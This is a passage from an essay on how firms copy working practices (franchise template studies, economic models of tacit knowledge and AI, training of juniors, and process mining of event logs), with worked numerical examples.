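A chain can also give the newcomer a template, meaning a working outlet or process to copy directly. Jensen and Szulanski (2007), in *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer*, studied this at Rank Xerox, the copier company's European arm. Rank Xerox was not a franchise, but it also needed to make practices that worked in one place work elsewhere. Over eight years the company made three successive efforts to transfer practices among its units in 15 countries. The researchers measured how far each unit adopted the practice and how well it then performed.

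The first and third efforts succeeded and the second failed. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge, in *Knowledge transfer*, that top management had backed all three equally and that complexity did not seem to explain the difference. He mainly attributed the failure to the company's lack of a working example of the practice it wanted to spread. Without one, managers found it harder to guide employees in other countries or show them what to do.

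The result is attractive partly because the company used a template, then went without one, then used one again. A steady improvement or decline over the eight years would not have made the middle effort the odd one out. But there were only three efforts, and only one lacked a template. A company might also lack a working example because the practice is new and nobody has yet got it to work. In that case, the second effort would have been riskier from the start, and a template would have been a sign that the practice was sound as well as a way of teaching it.

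Jensen's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines* (2006), identifies two main ways transfer methods help, which he calls reference and persuasion. Reference means that people can go back to the original and compare it with their copy, and persuasion means that they can show doubters that the routine works. A manual offers some reference but is poor at persuasion, since anyone can write down a procedure that has never worked.

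Szulanski gave INSEAD Knowledge an example of using a working original as a reference. A German chemical company built a plant in Thailand, copied its German processes exactly and ran into unexpected problems. Because everything else matched, its engineers soon traced the problems to differences in the local water. I doubt that anyone writing a manual in Germany would have thought to describe the water. Copying a working plant lets a company put off deciding which details matter until something goes wrong, while a manual's writer has to decide in advance.

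Firms that copy exactly therefore also copy many details that serve no purpose. Intel used the same wall paint in all its chip plants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, and Szulanski recalls a new Intel plant with a door that led nowhere, because the door in the original had led to another building. Copying everything was reasonable for Intel, which did not know which details mattered and could lose a fortune if its chips were faulty, but it would be less reasonable for a café.

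Many newcomers have no working outlet nearby to learn from. In *Knowledge Transfer for and through the Replication of Organisational Routines*, Gomes Junior (2021) studied Yázigi, a large Brazilian chain of language schools, and concluded that written versions of a routine are essential when people can't pass it on directly. But newcomers also needed somebody to direct them to the right document. This is only one case, but the finding is plausible.

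### Sticking to the plan abroad

Franchisors entering a new country usually expect to change some practices and must decide when. In *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, Szulanski and Jensen (2006) examined how closely a franchise followed recommended practices abroad and how quickly its network then grew. They found that staying close to the original practices brought remarkably rapid growth. Growth stalled under presumptive adaptation, which they define as changing a practice so early that the original can no longer help diagnose problems.

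Szulanski and Jensen followed this field study with a larger comparison, *Growing through copying* (2008), which used data from 23 countries on Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of postal and business-service shops. In each country, a master licensee bought the right to build a network of franchises and received a 52-week, 335-step plan for doing so. The average licensee followed about half the steps. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* reports that licensees who followed another 33 steps, or about a tenth of the plan, had 20 more stores after eight years. Following the entire plan was associated with 163 more stores than the average. The benefit faded after eight years, when adapting to local markets became more important.

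Those two figures don't fit a straight line. At 20 stores for every tenth of the plan, the missing half would be worth about 100 stores, so the estimated benefit of each additional tenth must rise as licensees get closer to full compliance. The 163 is best read as a rough estimate.

The plan was a document rather than a working outlet, so this is evidence for written description as much as for copying. Jensen says that each step is there for a reason but that "nobody knows for sure which of those 335 steps are important." If so, the plan's writers could list what had worked without knowing why, and a licensee could benefit by following every step. In this way, a manual can pass on more than its writer understands, provided the reader doesn't try to improve it too soon.

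BYU News contrasts two licensees. The one in Austria thought the American plan could not work there and looked for more educated franchisees who could innovate. These people wanted a higher return on their money than the business provided, so fewer candidates came forward and the network grew slowly. The Canadian licensee also thought the plan was wrong for his country but followed it exactly for four years, by which time he felt he knew what he could safely change. His network became the second largest in the company.

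Canada is next door to the United States and its shoppers are used to American chains, so the plan may have suited it better from the start. In the comparison across 23 countries, the number of steps completed may be partly a result of growth. A licensee with plenty of money and an eager market can complete more of the plan than one whose first few shops are struggling, which may never get to step 300.

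Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, found the same ambiguity in 122 transfers of good practice inside companies. They had expected adaptation to make transfers across borders easier, but it was associated with more difficulty. Perhaps changing a practice makes it harder to transfer, but people also tend to start changing things when a transfer is already going badly.

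### Do weak outlets deviate, or does deviation weaken them?

The largest of the five studies, *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012), examined whether outlets that departed from their chain's standard were more likely to close. MIT Sloan Management Review describes an earlier version, which covered nearly 2,500 outlets of an American chain selling business services, office supplies and photocopying. All opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that time, after an average of 3.4 years.

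Headquarters recommended a mix of 12 products and the share of an outlet's revenue that each should bring in, from 36 percent for the first to 2 percent for the last. The researchers measured how far each outlet's revenue departed from this mix and found that a departure of one standard deviation roughly doubled the risk of failure. A similarly large share of revenue from products not on the list also doubled it. But only about one outlet in 22 closed during the study, so most outlets that departed from the standard presumably survived.

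An outlet's revenue mix depends partly on things the owner doesn't control. Suppose an outlet takes $100 an hour, including $36 from the main product and $5 from unlisted products. A competitor opens next door and halves its sales of the main product. The outlet now takes $82 an hour, with the main product's share down from 36 to 22 percent and the share from unlisted products up from 5 to 6 percent. The owner has changed nothing, but the outlet has moved away from the standard on both measures and is more likely to close.

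To guard against this, the researchers allowed for each outlet's size, past growth and nearby competitors, so they were not simply comparing thriving outlets with dying ones. They also found that outlets with an unusual mix tended to sell unlisted products, which suggests that some owners had deliberately moved away from the standard. This makes it harder to blame the whole result on bad locations. But an owner usually notices that trade is falling before it shows in the annual figures, and may start stocking greetings cards in response. To rule this out, a chain would have to choose at random which outlets may depart from the standard, and none of the five studies included anything like that.

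I think the evidence favours copying closely at first, because the same result appears in closures, network growth and internal transfers, and each would need a different selection effect to explain it away. But the findings are less independent than they look, since Szulanski or Jensen worked on every one of these studies of copying, and two of the chains sold similar services to similar customers. The results may not apply where customers differ more, such as at a restaurant in a town where nobody eats beef.

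Part of the case for local adaptation is that survival is the wrong thing to measure. The researchers had no data on costs, so they couldn't tell whether the outlets that kept to the standard were the most profitable. An outlet's survival also doesn't reflect what the rest of the chain learns from it. Lou Groen's fish sandwich departed from the standard, and McDonald's would have missed out on a good product if he had kept to the menu. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* makes the related point that outlets sometimes depart from the format as a side effect of trying to pass useful lessons back to the firm. A chain might want a few outlets to take such risks even if their owners would be better off keeping to the standard.

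How much to copy also depends on what the customer is paying for. Someone buying photocopies mostly wants them cheap and legible, while a consulting client expects advice about his own company. In *Principles or templates?*, Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson (2019) studied 237 international consulting projects that drew on written knowledge. Projects that used ready-made templates (here documents, not working outlets) tended to be more cost-effective, while those that used general principles tended to respond better to customers.

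Jensen's dissertation comes closest to reconciling the two sides. He found that outlets that adapted the standard moderately did better than those that adapted it very little or a great deal, but that any adaptation early or late in an outlet's life was harmful. The early harm fits the Canadian licensee's decision to wait four years. The benefit in the middle may partly reflect good owners, who know what they can change and would have done well anyway. The late harm is harder to interpret, because an owner who is about to close has good reason to try selling something else.

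## What economic theory predicts when machines can learn undescribed know-how

### Unwritable or merely unwritten

The pepperoni trick stayed out of the pizza chain's manual although it would have been easy to write down. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, suspected that much of what economists called tacit knowledge could be written down, but that at current costs it wasn't worth the trouble. They also warned that a group may seem to work by feel when its members learned from a book so long ago that nobody opens it any more, as an experienced baker no longer looks at the recipe.

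A small calculation shows when a manual is worth writing. Suppose it costs *F* to write and saves *s* for each newcomer who uses it. A share *δ* of it goes out of date every year, so the firm spends *δF* a year on rewriting. The firm could also have earned interest on the money at a rate *r*. With *n* newcomers a year, the manual pays if

*n* × *s* > (*r* + *δ*) × *F*

Suppose the manual costs $12,000 to write, each newcomer who uses it saves the firm $500 in mistakes and supervision, and interest is 5 percent. If a tenth of the manual goes out of date each year, updates and interest cost $1,800 a year, so the firm needs to hire at least four people a year to cover the cost. If half of it goes out of date each year, as happened to XCON's rules, the annual cost is $6,600 and the firm needs to hire fourteen. A café with two branches that hires five people a year would therefore gain from writing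 down its opening routine, but perhaps not its seasonal menu.

AI can lower both sides of this condition, the cost of writing the manual and the benefit of having it, so cheaper writing may not lead firms to write more. If a language model can draft the manual from old emails for $3,000, even the fast-changing version is worth writing for four newcomers. But newcomers might also ask a model trained on the same emails. If that alone saved each of them $400 of the $500, the manual would add only $100, and the slow-changing version at its old cost would need eighteen newcomers to break even. With both changes, it would need five, compared with four before AI, so the firm's decision would hardly change.

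Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that Cowan and his colleagues had not separated knowledge about the world from skill. They also argued that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it. Such losses reduce *s* in the calculation above. If the lost part is what the newcomer needed, *s* may be close to zero, and then the manual isn't worth writing, however cheap it is to produce.

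The sociologist Harry Collins, who doubted the usual account of the bread machine, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people leave unsaid because they are keeping it secret or don't realize that anyone else needs to know it. The pepperoni trick is an example, and Cowan and his colleagues are right about it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. People can't calculate quickly enough to ride a bicycle by Polanyi's published rule for balancing, but a machine might. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to cycle in a particular city's traffic, depends on conventions that shift as people use them. Collins thought the only way to acquire it was to take part in the life of the people who share it.

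Collins would class the founder's feel for dough as mostly somatic and her judgement about credit as partly collective. Language models have weakened his view of collective knowledge, because they follow many social conventions that they learned from text without explicit instruction. His view holds up better for conventions that nobody writes down. If everyone on the founder's street knows that a certain family always pays after the harvest, nobody has much reason to mention it in an email.

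### Polanyi's paradox

For most of the history of computing, programmers needed explicit steps to automate a practice, so it made little difference why a practice was undescribed. The economist David Autor named this limit Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. People can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, or recognize a bird from a glimpse, without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor used the paradox to explain why computers had taken over much bookkeeping and clerical work while leaving cleaning and management largely to people.

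He described two ways round it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a few rules are enough, as McDonald's did with its scoops and pre-measured bags, or they can have a machine learn from examples. Chatterji and colleagues mention a senior lawyer who has developed an instinct for complex cases but struggles to explain it. A programmer could learn little by interviewing her, but her files record what each case looked like, what she did and how it ended, and a model can learn from those without anyone stating the rule.

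In 2014 Autor doubted that this approach would achieve very much, partly because a machine that is right on average may still miss important exceptions. It has since made a lot of progress, and Chatterji and colleagues list coding, planning, driving and research among the kinds of work machines now do.

The firm still has to replace the rule with a record of the work and some way of telling good results from bad ones. Chatterji and colleagues note that people can hand a task to a machine more easily if they can give it a measurable objective. This is easy for a loan, which the customer either repays or doesn't, but harder for the atmosphere in a café, because the founder may find it as hard to describe what she wants as to explain how she achieves it.

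### Hayek's local knowledge

Economists care about who holds know-how because it affects who should make decisions. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could direct an economy by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could gather the knowledge it needed. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place," such as which ships are about to sail half empty. A shipper who knows this can act on it today, but the ships will have left by the time he reports it to a board.

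Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether Hayek's argument still holds inside firms when machines can learn what local people know. They suggest that managers at Walmart's headquarters, with detailed sales data from its stores, can now know more than a shopkeeper about surplus stock or even a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. They model a headquarters and two local managers, each running a café, and ask who should own the cafés.

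Ownership matters in the model because contracts are incomplete. Headquarters would like a manager to study local tastes, but it can't specify in a contract how hard he must study them. He will put in as much effort as his share of the profits justifies, and his share depends on what he could earn if he and headquarters stopped working together.

The model divides profits by a rule called the Shapley value. Each of the three parties, headquarters and two managers, receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over all six orders in which they could join one at a time. In two of these orders, a given manager comes last and completes the business. In one, he joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the other three, he arrives before headquarters and can use only what he owns, because the model does not let the managers work together without headquarters.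 His reward for extra effort is therefore a third of what the effort adds to the whole business, plus a sixth of what it adds when he works with headquarters alone, plus half of what it adds when he works by himself.

Let *v* be what a little more effort adds when the manager and headquarters have only his café to work with. If headquarters directs both cafés together, the same effort adds *λv*. The coordination gain, *λ*, is at least 1, and it might be 1.5 if headquarters can put a dish he discovers on both menus. If the manager runs his café alone, his effort adds *αv*. His local autonomy, *α*, lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if he depends on headquarters for supplies and a brand. Write *G* for what his effort adds to the whole business, which is the same whoever owns the cafés. His reward for the extra effort is then

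*G*/3 + *λv*/6, if headquarters owns both cafés, and

*G*/3 + *v*/6 + *αv*/2, if each manager owns his own.

There is no third term in the upper line because a manager who owns nothing can earn nothing alone. Headquarters' ownership gives him the stronger incentive if *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2. Multiplying both sides by six gives

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. Everyone in the model invests too little because others take part of the gain, so a change that strengthens everyone's incentives raises the business's total value.

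With *α* at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Suppose *v* is $60. Leaving aside the part that doesn't change, a manager who owns his café gets $10 from the case where he works with headquarters and $6 from the case where he works alone, for a total of $16. A manager who owns nothing gets $10 times *λ*, which is also $16 when *λ* is 1.6 and $20 when *λ* is 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters' ownership might still be better at a *λ* of 1.4 if its own investment matters much more than the managers'.

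All this assumes that whoever owns a café also has the know-how to run it. Now suppose, following Hayek, that the know-how is inalienable, meaning it can't leave the manager's head, and that a café is worthless without it. When headquarters deals with one manager in the absence of the other, it gains nothing from owning the absent manager's café, so that part of the calculation no longer includes the coordination gain. A manager who owns nothing gets $10 whatever *λ* is, while one who owns his café still gets $16. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so the managers should own the cafés.

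If AI then makes the know-how alienable, headquarters can own it along with the ovens. The coordination gain counts again, so who should be in charge again depends on whether *λ* exceeds 1.6. In this model, AI can change who should be in charge even if it doesn't make anyone better at running a café.

Headquarters must also be able to take in what it has collected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their cafés. The sufficient condition becomes

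*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With ten cafés and *α* at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them and about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI might therefore strengthen the case for central control just by reading reports faster, even if the local know-how in them had always been written down.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is built on the assumption that AI can codify local know-how. They support this assumption with examples, such as systems that learn from call transcripts or fleets of self-driving cars, and others that find fraud patterns no person could have listed. They also point to growing concentration in American retail, where the four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. But much of that rise came before machines could learn tacit knowledge from records, so satellites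 and barcodes probably contributed more to it than AI did.

### Know-how that flows the other way

Headquarters has tacit knowledge too, and Goldfarb argues that AI may make it available to local owners. With a powerful enough model, a restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers at a level that once required a large company's resources, and might then not need the franchisor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect, but reply that headquarters will still have the advantage where *λ* is high and *α* is low.

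That answer takes *λ* and *α* as given, but Goldfarb's examples suggest that AI could change both. If the restaurant owner can do more by himself, *α* goes up, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 moves the threshold from 1.6 to 2.8. Goldfarb also points to platforms such as Shopify, which give small sellers logistics, payments and analytics but leave the business decisions to them. Where a platform can provide most of the coordination, a common owner adds less by coordinating, so the *λ* that favours central ownership is smaller.

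Goldfarb's route may be harder. He expects AI to spread widely, as computers and the internet did, and it has. But a model that anyone can use is trained mostly on public information, which may cover marketing in general but not what a particular franchisor pays for flour. The franchisor usually holds the sales records from every outlet, while each franchisee has only his own. Knott's printers also did worse after leaving their franchise, although they had already learned its routines, which suggests that they were less autonomous than they supposed. A model might have helped them forecast, but it is less clear that it would have made them stick to the routines.

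The claim that writing loses information bears on this argument as well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat know-how as something that either can or can't leave its holder, whereas Johnson and colleagues would expect most of it to travel incompletely. It is easy to add a middle case to the model. Suppose that when a manager is absent, headquarters' copy of his know-how preserves only a share *k* of the extra value from coordination. In place of *λ*, the comparison then uses 1 + *k*(*λ* − 1), and the condition becomes

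*λ* > 1 + 3*α*/*k*

With a perfect copy, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 1.6, as before. If half the extra value survives, the threshold rises to 2.2. As *k* approaches zero, no coordination gain is large enough, which is Hayek's case. So the prediction of central control depends on how good the copies are, which is an empirical question.

### Knowledge that only machines share

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count know-how as codified once it is in a database or a model's weights. A manual writer would use the word more narrowly, because nobody can read the weights. Headquarters could own a model of the founder's credit decisions and run it in four hundred cafés without being able to explain how she decides. Chatterji and colleagues call this machine-tacit knowledge, and it can be transferred to a new owner even if nobody has ever put it into words.

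A firm can copy a model's weights without putting the know-how into words, but the weights fit only the model they came from. To move to a newer model with a different design, the firm must train it on the founder's original ledger or on examples produced by the old model. A firm that throws away its records after training may be unable to transfer its know-how to a newer model.

People who work with the model may still need an explanation. If it advises against giving a customer credit, the manager would like to know whether that is because the customer has paid late before or because the ledger contains few people like her. In the second case, he might reasonably overrule it. Methods from machine interpretability, the field that tries to make the workings of models understandable, help with this. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, and distillation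 trains a simpler model to imitate a complicated one.

Chatterji and colleagues suggest treating interpretability as a form of codification. The firm would write something like a page of the manual, but after a machine had learned the practice instead of before. The page would probably be incomplete, because if a few readable rules reproduced all of the model's decisions, the firm could have used the rules instead of the model. Still, a partial explanation may be enough for a manager who only wants to know when to doubt the model. Chatterji and colleagues also suggest that when intelligence is cheap, knowledge that people can read may be one of the things that remain scarce. They offer this as a possibility to investigate and don't estimate how scarce it might be.

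Copying a model also does not renew what it has learned. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) gives the example of Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answered one another's questions and whose archive helped to train the first language models. The forum received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models appeared but accelerated afterwards, as programmers found it easier to ask a model. Each programmer made a sensible choice, but together they stopped producing the record that the models had learned from. The same could happen within a firm if its staff let the model make credit decisions and stopped recording their own.

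Experts may also lose some of their skill. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the system, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, a firm that expects its experts to correct the model's mistakes should be careful about how much of their work it gives to the model.

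### Whether seniors will still train juniors

Firms have always had a reason to avoid training people in general skills, because a competitor can hire them afterwards, a problem the economist Gary Becker described. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains how employers usually get round it. Juniors do useful work while they learn, so the firm recovers its costs before they leave. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate reviewing contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, she has no obvious way to pay for her training.

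Ide studies what this does to a whole economy. Everyone in his model works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. A novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices would pay to learn from the best, but they have no savings, and no bank will lend against tacit knowledge, which it can't check or repossess. They can pay only by accepting lower wages, and wages can't fall below zero. At the top firms, many more novices want to work for nothing than there are places.

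Each expert's project consists of *N* units of routine work. Machines do *I* of them and novices do the other *N* − *I*, so *N* − *I* is also the number of novices who learn from each expert. In the long run, output grows from one period to the next by a factor of

(*N* − *I*)ᶿ

where *θ* is larger the further the best experts stand above the rest. The more novices each expert trains, the faster the best experts' methods spread.

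Ide gives an example of what happens when machines take over more of the routine work. In it, *N* is 2.7, *θ* is 0.5 and machines are twice as productive as novices. At first, machines do 1 unit of the work and each expert trains 1.7 novices on average, so output grows by about 30 percent a period. If machines take over another half unit, output immediately rises by 68 percent, but each expert now trains only 1.2 novices and growth falls to about 10 percent a period. After three periods, output is roughly what it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16 percent lower than it would have been. Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to make a forecast.

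Every novice in this example still has a job, but the best experts need fewer of them, so more novices learn from worse teachers. A count of entry-level jobs would not show this harm. The best experts have no reason to prevent it, because they can't charge novices for the training's future value. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to the future.

Automation can also increase training and growth. If machines save experts enough supervision time, each expert can run more projects and train more novices in total. Technology that creates new work for novices also raises growth. In an extension, Ide shows that automating work that teaches novices nothing does not harm training. So a café's training would probably not suffer if it bought a dishwasher, but it might if it bought a dough-shaping machine.

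Early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but it is incomplete. Ide cites one study in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. Ide also cites a Danish study that found little effect on earnings. Catrinescu reports newer American payroll data showing that, by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The OECD and the European Central Bank are more cautious about blaming AI for young people's difficulties. Ide's argument depends on juniors moving to worse mentors, which none of these figures measure.

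In the payroll data, young workers lost ground mainly in occupations that rely on documented knowledge, such as textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that people learn through practice. So far, AI seems to have displaced people most where the knowledge was already written down, which doesn't fit well with the idea that its main effect is to capture what nobody has described.

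Catrinescu expects that to change as models absorb more tacit knowledge, but distinguishes between knowledge an AI vendor can learn from many customers and knowledge only one firm has, such as why it made a certain decision in 2019. In Catrinescu's simulation, firms first cut juniors and later rely on them again, because a junior with a good model can do more of what seniors used to do. Juniors make up 58 percent of staff at the start and 66 percent by 2035, or 75 percent in a firm that captures its own seniors' judgement. These figures depend heavily on how fast tacit knowledge becomes codified, which nobody has measured. Training also gets harder in the simulation, because juniors can become seniors only by practising on work the model can't do, and there is less of that work every year.

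In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo look more closely at the bargain between one senior and one junior. With AI, a junior who knows less than the AI has nothing to offer, but a fully trained person can produce more than before. Rayo describes the first effect in Abraham Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026): "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." Which effect is larger depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.718), training is sure to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

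It may seem odd for that constant to turn up in a law firm. A simplified calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces *B* a year indefinitely, and everyone discounts the future at a rate *r*. The junior works for nothing until her training ends after *T* years. She may leave at any time and earn whatever she can already produce, so the senior has to release his knowledge slowly enough that she would rather stay. This limits her output at time *t* to

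*B* × e⁻ʳ⁽ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁾

The senior collects that output until she graduates, and its total value to him at the start is

*B* × *T* × e⁻ʳᵀ

A longer training period gives him more years of free work, but the junior must then start with less knowledge and produce less. The value is highest when *T* is 1/*r*. Her output on the first day is then *B*/e, so a graduate produces e times as much as a beginner.

At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, training lasts five years, and an associate who will eventually produce $600,000 a year starts at about $221,000. An AI that can do $200,000 worth of work by itself doesn't affect her training, because she already starts above that level. If the AI can do $300,000 worth, the ratio of her eventual output to the AI's is 2. The senior must bring her up to the AI's level at once and can spread out only the rest of his teaching, so training shrinks to about three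 and a half years. With AI at $500,000, it takes eleven months, which may be too short for the senior to recover the cost of taking her on. But if AI does $300,000 worth of work alone and also raises a trained lawyer's output to $900,000, the ratio is 3 and training again lasts five years.

The exact threshold depends on assumptions that no real firm meets, such as that a junior can leave freely with everything she has learned. If the ratio falls below e, training may continue, but its profitability is no longer certain. The more useful point is that progress in AI can help or harm training, depending on whether it does more for beginners' tasks or for experts' output. A firm could estimate the ratio for its own staff, but it would have to separate a senior's contribution from that of the AI she uses.

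An AI trained on the senior's own cases could also give him less reason to take on a junior. Ide mentions that AI might teach novices directly, by giving them many examples and guidance whenever they want it. The junior might learn more this way, but the senior would no longer control how fast she learns, and in Garicano and Rayo's model that control makes her stay.

Rayo suggests that universities could train students until they are immediately more useful than AI alone, or that governments could subsidize apprenticeships. He also suggests that juniors could agree to work for lower pay for a while after their training. Firms would need a way to enforce these agreements, since the underlying problem is that a junior can't credibly promise to pay later.

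## Analysis of records: what logs, emails and digitised files reveal about a practice

Taylor needed an observer with a stopwatch to time each part of a job. Much office work now passes through software that records the time of every step, so a firm can often reconstruct how its staff handle an order or a complaint without watching them or asking them to describe it. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi consider this especially useful to auditors, because the software creates the record automatically and independently of the person being audited.

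### From a log to a map

Process mining uses event logs to reconstruct the sequence of steps that people actually follow. An event log is a table with one row for each step and at least three columns, for the case the step belongs to, the activity and the time. Other columns may give the employee, the customer or the amount of money. In *Process Mining*, the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst counts Taylor among the method's forerunners, though Taylor timed single tasks rather than following a case from beginning to end, as process mining does.

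Preparing this table can take a long time, because business software stores the data across many databases and the recorded times may be too coarse to show which of two steps came first. In a widely used log from a Dutch hospital, many entries give only a date, so 85 percent of events have the same time as the event before them.

Suppose a shop's manual says that a clerk must check the customer's receipt, get a manager's approval and then pay the refund. Last year's log contains 1,000 refunds. In 820 of them, the staff took these three steps in order. In 130, the clerk checked the receipt and paid without approval. In the other 50, the manager sent the refund back for a second receipt check and then approved it, and the clerk paid. Software counts how often each step comes directly after another:

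| Step | Next step | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt check | Manager approval | 920 |
| Receipt check | Payment | 130 |
| Manager approval | Payment | 870 |
| Manager approval | Receipt check | 50 |

The 920 consists of one trip to the manager for each of the 820 ordinary refunds and two for each of the 50 that went back. The software can turn the table into a process map by drawing each step as a box and each row as an arrow. Most commercial tools show this kind of map as soon as someone loads a log.

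The map is useful for a first look, but it doesn't show which arrows belong to the same refund. A second shop could have the same four counts if its clerks paid all 50 of the returned refunds without going back to the manager, 80 other refunds skipped approval, and 870 followed the manual. Managers in the first shop were eventually satisfied with the 50 refunds they had queried, but managers in the second never approved theirs. An auditor would want to know which shop she was in, and she would have to look at the whole path of each refund to find out.

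A map like this also allows paths that nobody took. Van der Aalst gives the example of 800 pizzas, each of which got tomato, cheese and salami once, in any of six orders. Because each topping sometimes came directly after each of the others, the map has arrows both ways between them, and someone following it could loop back and add salami ten times. Better methods show that the cooks can add the toppings in any order but add each only once.

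Researchers score a map in two ways. Fitness measures how much of the recorded work the map can reproduce, and precision measures how much of what the map allows actually happens. A map that allows any step to follow any other has perfect fitness but low precision, so it doesn't show how the work is done.

### Checking the map against the manual

The next step is to compare what people did with what the manual requires, which specialists call conformance checking. *Impact of Threshold Setting for Event Log Repair on Conformance Checking* describes a common method, in which software compares the written procedure with the recorded path and marks each step as matching, missing from the log or absent from the procedure. In the first shop, each of the 130 refunds has one missing step and each of the 50 has two extra steps, so 82 percent of refunds conform to the manual.

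Suppose the log also gives amounts, and all 130 refunds without approval were for less than £20. This suggests an unwritten rule that small refunds don't need a manager's approval. The analyst should also count the small refunds that did go to a manager. If there were none, the staff apparently follow the rule consistently. If there were 300, certain clerks may just be skipping approval when the shop is busy.

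Even if the pattern is perfectly consistent, the log can't show whether anyone permitted it. The managers may have agreed on the limit years ago, or the clerks may have discovered that the till lets small refunds through. The log doesn't give a reason for the limit either. If the reason is that a manager's time costs more than a small refund, the limit should rise with wages, but if it is only a setting on the till, there may be no good reason for £20. The log also offers little guidance on cases that have never come up. If a clerk tried to refund his own £15 purchase, for example, a model trained on these records would probably approve it.

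The 130 refunds may have been approved without the approval being recorded. For example, a manager might have nodded from across the shop without pressing a button. *A novel trace-based sampling method for conformance checking* lists incorrect recording, corrupted data and technical faults among the possible causes of an apparent deviation.

Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, propose an order for investigating mismatches between a log and the written procedure. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed six practitioners, who had an average of 13 years' experience in analysing processes. The analyst first checks whether the log is wrong, then whether the written procedure is wrong, and then whether the case is a justified exception that the procedure leaves out for practical reasons. Only the remaining cases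 count as true deviations. The analyst groups similar ones and judges whether their effect is good, bad or neutral, and whether they are worth acting on. The firm should try to prevent harmful deviations and consider adopting good ones, which would mean changing the manual.

Grohs and colleagues did not use employees' good intentions as a test, because people who mean well may not see the consequences of what they do. Most of the other questions can't be answered from the log alone. For example, the analyst will probably have to ask a manager whether small refunds are a justified exception.

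A firm can also reduce false alarms by writing its procedure differently. *Bridging Imperative Process Models and Process Data Queries* (2025) describes an order for printer paper in which the process owner let staff skip some steps to save time. A check against the full procedure still flags the order. The paper suggests checking a few essential rules instead of the whole sequence of steps. The shop could replace its three-step sequence with a rule that nobody pays a refund of £20 or more without approval. The software would then stop flagging the 130.

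### Deviation rates in real logs

Something very like the refund example happened in Vienna, where Handler and Preslmayr audited a purchasing process for the city (*Case Study*, 2023). They could examine all 2,550 cases from 2019 instead of the traditional sample, according to Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023). In 17 percent of the orders that reached the invoice stage, nobody had formally released the order. All of these orders were for office supplies, which did not need a release, so the missing releases were not the serious failure of control they appeared to be.

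About 7 percent of cases began with an invoice, and staff entered the order only afterwards. Some employees were evidently buying things first and asking for authorization later, which the auditors considered undesirable. In both groups, a step that normally comes before the invoice was missing or late. The auditors used the purchasing rules to tell which group was acceptable.

The auditors also found gaps that they could not fill by analysing the records. The rules required staff to check every invoice before payment, but staff did not record these checks consistently, so the auditors couldn't tell whether staff had made them. In 1.4 percent of cases, the log contained only an order, probably because someone had cancelled it without recording this in the system. The auditors had to ask the department why about 6 percent of payments were late, and it said that in some cases it had still been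 sorting out problems with what the supplier had delivered.

Handler and Preslmayr explain that the auditors did not have to work out the process from the log alone, because the department gave them a detailed written description, which they simplified because the full process was too complicated to analyse. The log was most useful for checking the existing description.

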